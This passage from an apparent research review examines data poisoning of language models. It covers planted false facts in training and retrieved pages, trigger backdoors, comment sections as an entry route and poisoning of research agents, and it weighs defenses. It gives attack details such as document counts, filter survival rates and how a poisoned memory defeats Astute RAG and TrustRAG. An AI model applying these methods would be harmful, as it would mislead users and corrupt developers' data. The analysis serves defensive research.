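| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
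| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

One model nearly always preferred the false capital when asked directly, but its answers in the game rarely led to that city. Yet accuracy in the game fell by more than the increase in choices of the false capital can explain. The rest of the drop may come from games in which some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, since such a mixture can point to a third city.

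For retrieval defenses, the direct test is probably the better guide, because Astute RAG and TrustRAG have the model write down what it remembers. Another experiment suggests that writing a fact down can bring out the falsehood. Tian and Rizoiu asked three poisoned models for facts about a country's capital, such as its currency or continent. The model gave the fact that fits the false city for 63 of 231 questions when it had to name the capital first, but only once when it gave just the requested fact. The low count in the shorter format doesn't prove that the models resisted the poisoning, since a model can recall that France uses the euro without thinking of a city.

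### A false story without its number

The same paper used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts said that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people over various fire-related offenses and charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires.

Tian and Rizoiu trained a small Qwen model on 100 passages from false posts about the fires, which made up 1.76% of a short training run, and trained others on corrected versions of the posts or on unrelated text. They then asked each model for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson. The claim that police had arrested people for arson appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, compared with three from those trained on the corrected posts and one from those trained on unrelated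 text.

Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183. Others gave 13 or 133, so a check that searches a model's answers for the planted number would miss many that repeat the false story. The researchers also varied the number and the wording separately to see which mattered. Passages that mentioned "arrests for arson" led to the false claim in 58% of answers when the number was 24 and in 67% when it was 183, while passages that mentioned charges never led to it.

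### Vaccine misinformation at 0.001% of the data

Alber and colleagues tested a much smaller share of poison. They planted false medical information in a widely used training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US health agency. In one test, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, this took about 2,000 articles and led to 4.8% more harmful content. The researchers generated 150,000 false medical articles within a day.

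The vaccine experiment is better evidence than the capitals experiment that a tiny share of a large training set can have a measurable effect, but its effect was much smaller. The 0.001% figure alone does not show how hard the attack was, because the difficulty also depends on how much of the dataset discussed vaccines accurately. Two thousand articles could be a large share of the text about one vaccine side effect but a very small share of the text about vaccination.

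### What the 250-document result measures

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish, so that the model would learn to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

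The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest, so the number of poisoned documents predicted success much better than their percentage of the data. Souly and colleagues found the same in smaller experiments with a trigger that switched the model from English to German. The pattern also held when they poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

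This does not mean that 250 documents can teach a model that Berlin is the capital of France. Clean documents would not normally contain the trigger, so adding billions of them does not teach the model a different response to it. But they would add many more statements that the capital of France is Paris, and each would weaken the effect of the false ones.

A false claim about an obscure subject is closer to the trigger experiment. If only a few accurate documents give the bridge's opening date, 250 false ones would far outnumber them, and a larger training set might add few more accurate ones. The bushfire experiment gives this some support, since 100 short passages affected many answers about a specific event. However, that training run was tiny, so the experiment does not show that a false claim would survive among billions of other documents.

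Teaching a model a date may also be harder than teaching it to write gibberish, because the model has to give the date in response to many different questions. Souly and colleagues say future work should test whether more complex behavior needs more documents. They also say they did not check whether their backdoors survive realistic alignment training.

### Share of the training data and share per fact

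The percentage of the whole training set that an attacker controls is a poor measure of an attack on one fact. Suppose a training set has 10 billion documents and an attacker adds 500 that make a false claim. The numbers of honest documents below are invented.

| Subject of the planted documents | Honest documents about it | Planted share of all training documents | Planted share of documents about the subject |
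|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | 1,000,000 | 0.000005% | 0.05% |
| Founding date of a regional museum | 500 | 0.000005% | 50% |
| Opening date of the Varnholt Bridge | 20 | 0.000005% | 96% |
| An invented trigger phrase | 0 | 0.000005% | 100% |

The attacker's share of the training data is the same in every row, but the attack would probably fail on the first subject and would have a good chance of succeeding on the bridge.

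Suppose the developer collects ten times as much text, with ten times as many honest documents about each subject. The planted share falls to about 9% for the museum and 71% for the bridge but stays at 100% for the trigger. This is why the number of planted documents needed could stay constant for a trigger but grow with the training set for a fact.

The two experiments with graded amounts of false text allow a rough comparison:

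| Experiment | False share of all training text | False share of statements about each fact | Result favoring the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churina and colleagues | 10% | 10% | 5–9% |
| Churina and colleagues | 50% | 50% | 27–33% |
| Tian and Rizoiu, two small models | 21% | 52% | 54.5% |
| Tian and Rizoiu, two small models | 35% | 68% | 100% |

Churina and colleagues' training text covered only the tested facts, so the two shares are equal in their rows. Tian and Rizoiu's false statements made up a smaller part of the training text but had a larger effect. Part of the difference in effect comes from scoring, because Tian and Rizoiu made the model choose between two answers, while Churina and colleagues also allowed ambiguous ones. Without the ambiguous answers, Churina and colleagues' result at 50% would be between about 36% and 51%, not far from Tian and Rizoiu's 54.5%.

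In both experiments, the falsehood began to compete with the truth when about as many statements supported one as the other. This is not a general threshold. The models had already learned the true facts in pretraining, probably from far more documents than the later training contained, but the newer text still changed their answers. An attacker may therefore need fewer documents if they arrive together in a late update than if they are scattered through pretraining.

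Obscure facts are easier to attack mainly because the false claims compete with less true text. The model does not necessarily learn falsehoods about them more quickly. In Churina and colleagues' experiment, which used the same mixture of true and false text for every fact, specialized facts were more stable than well-known ones.

### Deduplication

Developers routinely remove repeated text before training, which would weaken the simplest attacks. Tian and Rizoiu built their statements about capitals from only five sentence patterns, so 1,000 false statements contained many copies of the same few sentences. If each statement were a separate document, a filter for exact duplicates would leave only a handful of the false statements. It would also remove most of the repeated true ones, so the numbers of true and false statements might end up nearly equal.

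Varied wording makes deduplication less effective. Churina and colleagues rewrote each fact in different styles, and an exact-match filter would miss most of those versions. In Lee and Kim's tests on retrieved passages, a filter based on shared words also caught none of the reworded groups. Zhang and colleagues argue, but did not test, that planted dialogues about facts and products would pass most filters because they are in ordinary English and lack the formatting errors that filters look for. None of these training experiments compared models trained with and without deduplication, so the size of its benefit is unknown.

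### Source filtering

A developer can also exclude unreliable sites, as the makers of TildeOpen did with domains under EU sanctions. This doesn't depend on how a claim is worded, so it should stop even well-written falsehoods from those sites. It cannot stop false claims on sites the developer trusts, and it also removes accurate pages from the excluded sites. The evidence here is also indirect, because the training experiments show what false documents do once they are in the data, and none measures how much blocking sources reduces the effect.

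Alber and colleagues tested a different kind of screen, which checks a model's output against a database of established medical relationships. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that it caught 91.9% of harmful responses and that 81.3% of the responses it flagged were harmful. Such a screen can protect users even after the model has learned a falsehood, but it needs a reliable database for the subject.

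### Later correction

More training on clean text does not always remove a false fact. In the experiment with false capitals, Tian and Rizoiu trained the poisoned models further on geography text that left out the affected countries. After this training, the number of answers naming the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. But Souly and colleagues found that clean training slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, so the effect of clean text may depend on what the model has learned.

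Training on the true statements worked much better. Afterward, the same models preferred the right capital in 98.8% of direct comparisons, but their margin of preference was about a third of that of models that received the same correction without ever having seen the falsehoods. When Tian and Rizoiu explicitly told the models to use the false capital, the previously poisoned models picked it on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the others.

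Correction worked less well when the poisoned text had replaced the true statements instead of appearing beside them. The models again preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly below chance. Models without the earlier poisoning scored 88.4% after the same correction. The poisoned models' yes-or-no answers had become almost useless, and most of their failures did not involve the false capital. This result may not be typical, because it comes from three runs of one small model, and other models lost the ability to play the game even without poisoning.

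Accurate text in the prompt can help without retraining. When Tian and Rizoiu gave the models trained on false bushfire posts a correct account of the legal categories, none of the models' 12 answers mentioned arson arrests, although three still gave a wrong number of charges. A RAG system that retrieves an accurate page could have the same effect.

Training on the true facts also requires the developer to know which facts the model has wrong, and general tests of knowledge may not reveal them. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model to place the spleen on the wrong side of the body. It gave the wrong side in all 12 targeted tests. On MMLU, a broad exam with 14,042 questions, it scored only 0.2 points below a model trained on the correct location. Only two of those questions were about where the spleen is, and the model trained on the wrong location answered both correctly.

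## When training data and retrieved pages carry the same claim

An attacker may not need separate attacks to change a model's memory and the pages it retrieves, because developers collect training text from the same public web that search engines index. If an attacker publishes pages that date the Varnholt Bridge to 1958, a crawler may copy them into a training set while a search engine returns them to RAG systems. A model trained on that crawl could then produce the 1958 date from memory and also retrieve pages that repeat it.

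Training data and retrieved pages already overlap without any attacker. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted 118 million articles by state-controlled or state-influenced news outlets from FineWeb, a public collection of crawled text for training models. Such outlets supplied 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. If a model learned about a subject from those articles and then retrieves more of them, the agreement between its prior knowledge and the retrieved pages is not independent confirmation.

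No published experiment appears to have poisoned both the training data and the retrieved pages and then tested a defense that uses the model's prior knowledge. The combined effect is therefore an inference from separate findings that false training text can change a model's prior knowledge and that a few planted pages can change the text retrieved for it.

### The same claim inside Astute RAG and TrustRAG

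Suppose a search for the bridge's opening date returns two honest pages that give 1931, two planted pages that give 1958 and one page with no date. Astute RAG adds a passage written from the model's memory and groups the passages that agree:

| What the model remembers | Passages for 1931 | Passages for 1958 | Date supported by both memory and a page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 3 | 2 | 1931 |
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | Neither |
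| 1958 | 2 | 3 | 1958 |

Wang and colleagues, who designed Astute RAG, describe the model's memory as reflecting a consensus in its training data. Astute RAG's final step weighs how often a claim appears and whether different sources confirm it. In the last row, both factors favor the false date, 1958. With only one planted page, each date would have two passages, but 1958 would still be the only one supported by both memory and a page. The model might still choose 1931 if the honest pages were more thorough.

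A single planted page, or several worded differently, can get past TrustRAG's clustering stage. Zhou and colleagues intended the second stage to rebut malicious documents. In that stage, the model generates its own passage, which gives 1958 because its training data was poisoned. It then drops retrieved passages that conflict with the most consistent information, and these could now be the honest ones. Finally, it answers from whichever it rates as more reliable, its own passage or the remaining retrieved ones, and both give 1958.

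Removing every planted page would not fully solve the problem, because the model would still have learned 1958 in training and the two accurate pages would have to outweigh that. Ordinary RAG, which does not prompt the model to write down information from memory, might be more likely to use the date on those pages. A memory-based defense could therefore do worse than no defense when the model has learned the false claim in training.

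### What agreement is worth

Suppose two witnesses answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If the witnesses judge independently, both are right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). When they agree, the probability that they are right is

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 94%.

If the second witness merely copied the first, they always agree, and the probability stays at 80%. When copying is possible but not certain, the answer lies in between:

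| Chance that the second witness copied the first | Probability that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 94% |
| 25% | 89% |
| 50% | 86% |
| 75% | 83% |
| 100% | 80% |

A defense that wrongly assumes independence would put the error rate of agreed answers at about 6% when it is actually 20%. Extra copies widen this gap. Five independent sources that agree would be right 99.9% of the time, while five copies of one source would still be right only 80% of the time. The 80% figure describes ordinary sources and is too high for a question the attacker has chosen, where the model's memory and the page may both be wrong every time.

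A system could avoid giving a page more weight when the model's memory agrees with it. That would remove the false confirmation, but a poisoned memory could still reduce the weight given to legitimate pages that contradict it.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested how open models combine messages by giving them arithmetic problems along with messages that proposed answers. An exact repeat of a message added little, as it should. A different message proposing the same answer still moved the model, though less than the first message. A remembered passage and a planted page would usually differ in wording, so a model that discounts exact repeats might still count them as two pieces of evidence. The experiment did not test that combination.

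The models also adopted wrong answers more readily when they already found them plausible. For example, if a model tends to miscalculate 4 × 28 + 15 as 137 instead of 127, a faulty calculator that reports 137 is more likely to mislead it than one that reports a less plausible wrong number. The tendencies that Kawada and Kellis measured arose without an attack, but an attacker could create one deliberately by planting text in the training data.

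*When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026), a study of conflicts between languages, comes closer to the conditions of RAG. Given conflicting evidence, models were least accurate when their memory was wrong in both languages. However, nobody had poisoned that memory, and questions that a model gets wrong in two languages may be harder.

### Public comments as a route into training data

An attacker does not need a website to put text on the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comment sections, where outsiders can add text to pages they do not own. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that an attempted comment ends up in a training set:

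P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(text survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering).

The researchers looked for comment systems on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. To avoid posting falsehoods on real sites, they replaced existing comments in stored copies of pages with planted questions and answers, 37.5 words long on average. They then processed the pages with the tools used to build Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Each percentage below applies to what remained after the previous step:

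| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment system | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3 (0.067%). That comparison assumes an attacker who tries every page in the crawl. Getting 250 planted pages into the dataset would take about 190,000 attempts on randomly chosen pages. Most would fail because the page has no comment system. On pages that have one, about 4% of comments would get through. The 250 figure comes from Souly and colleagues' trigger experiments, and a false claim that competes with true text may need more pages.

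The estimate could be too high for real sites because it does not account for moderators or protections against automated posting. In a larger count by the same researchers, only about 23% of pages with comments let people comment without an account. Other developers' filters may be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's.

The filters evaluate each page as a whole, so a short false comment on a good page can pass with it. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments. Using GPT-4.1 to revise the planted comments over several rounds did not significantly improve their survival. Advertisements are another way to place text on other people's pages, but the researchers found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in the crawl.

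Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. This would remove backdoors much more often than false claims. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote pages that had passed the filters, only 1.2% of the planted gibberish survived, and one trigger phrase survived in 6.7% of cases. Claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3% of cases.

Planting a claim in the training data does not always change the finished chatbot. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favored one of two competitors, such as Citroen over Renault. When planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the largest model preferred the attacker's choice in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for an unpoisoned model. After both models were trained on example conversations, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%, so most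 of the effect disappeared. Smaller models kept more of it. This is the best evidence against assuming that the combined attack would work, since Astute RAG and TrustRAG normally use models that have had such training. It is not conclusive, because the models were small and the claims were about which brand is better, not a specific date. By contrast, the earlier pretraining experiment by Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that planted preferences survived alignment.

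Comments can also reach a model through search. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that run many searches and write a report. For 176 questions on 11 topics, user-written pages, such as Reddit threads, made up 17% to 23% of the URLs that three open agents retrieved. The same few pages often appeared for different questions on the same topic, so an attacker would not need to guess a user's wording.

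The researchers simulated the attack by altering search results before an agent received them. When a search returned one page's altered snippet, with as few as 13 added words, the agent's report mentioned the promoted product or business 38% to 51% of the time. When the text was inside a full Reddit thread, where it made up at most 4% of the words, the rate was 30% to 53%. One comment could in principle reach a model through both training data and retrieved pages, but the two studies used different texts and models, and neither followed a comment through both.

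### Search changes first

A planted page can affect answers once a search engine has indexed it, which took no more than 25 days for many of the pages in Guerra and colleagues' experiment. Lu and colleagues note that poisoning the retrieved documents works without retraining the model. To change what a model learns in training, the page must still be online when a crawler visits, and a developer must then train a model on data that includes that crawl and release it. There seems to be no published measurement of how long this takes across developers.

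Until then, if a model learned 1931, its memory can still counter the planted pages. This protection could disappear when the operator switches to a newer model, even if the pages and the defense stay the same. Operators who rely on this defense should therefore retest it after each model upgrade.

The delay also makes the attack harder to plan. An attacker may wait months to learn whether the training-data part of the attack worked, and cannot easily adjust it. Meanwhile, honest authors may publish corrections that enter the same crawl.

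### Asking a second model

A system could put the same question to a model from another developer. If that model answers 1931 from its training data, the disagreement is a reason to doubt 1958. If it also answers 1958, the agreement supports that date only if the second model's training data took it from a different source. That is hard to ensure because different datasets can contain the same pages. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3 and all of those in two other open datasets, DCLM and FineWeb. Models trained on different datasets could therefore have been trained on the same comment.

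*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. The 60% does not measure shared training data alone, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and some answer keys may be faulty.

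*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. But the errors would be correlated even without that overlap, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

High confidence does not rule out a shared mistake either. In an exploratory test on 46 difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were confident in many of the wrong answers they shared. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

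A second model is therefore more useful for casting doubt on an answer than for confirming it, and it may have no answer on a subject as obscure as the bridge.

### Comparing older models and older pages

A model whose training data ended before the false claim appeared cannot have learned it from the attacker. If last year's model gives 1931 as the opening date of an old bridge and this year's gives 1958, something is probably wrong, because that date should not change. The comparison is little help with questions such as who holds an office or what a medical guideline recommends, because a newer model ought to answer those differently.

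This check requires the operator to still have a model from before the campaign, and a patient attacker may have started earlier than anyone noticed. The older model may also be less accurate, so some differences will come from its own mistakes.

Graf and colleagues suggest a similar check on training pages but did not test it. A developer could compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. This could expose a late addition to an old page, but it cannot help when there is no earlier copy. Most new comments are harmless, so the developer would also need another way to decide which to remove.

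### Tracing a claim to its source

The most direct response is to find out whether what the model learned in training and what the retrieved page says came from the same source. The operator can check the page through its address. But a model does not normally keep a record of which training documents a fact came from, so the operator depends on the developer for that information.

Graf and colleagues propose that, before training, developers remove comments, filter them separately from the main text, or give less weight to pages that let anyone post. Each option would also lose genuine corrections and first-hand knowledge from readers. In the tests on deep-research agents, Zhang and colleagues found that dropping all user-written pages blocked the attack but made the reports worse.

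Tracing can also start from a known error. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) scores documents in a RAG collection by how highly they ranked, how closely they match the question and how much they influenced the wrong answer, then isolates those likely to have caused it. The method works only after someone notices that the answer is wrong, and it covers only the retrieval collection, not what the model learned in training.

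Labels inside a text are not reliable evidence of where it came from. Kawada and Kellis show that if a model gives extra weight to a label such as "official archive", anyone who can write that label gets the same advantage. Like Zhao and colleagues, they recommend cryptographic verification instead. Verification can establish who supplied a page, but the archive's genuine page would still be wrong if its staff had copied 1958 from one of the attacker's pages.
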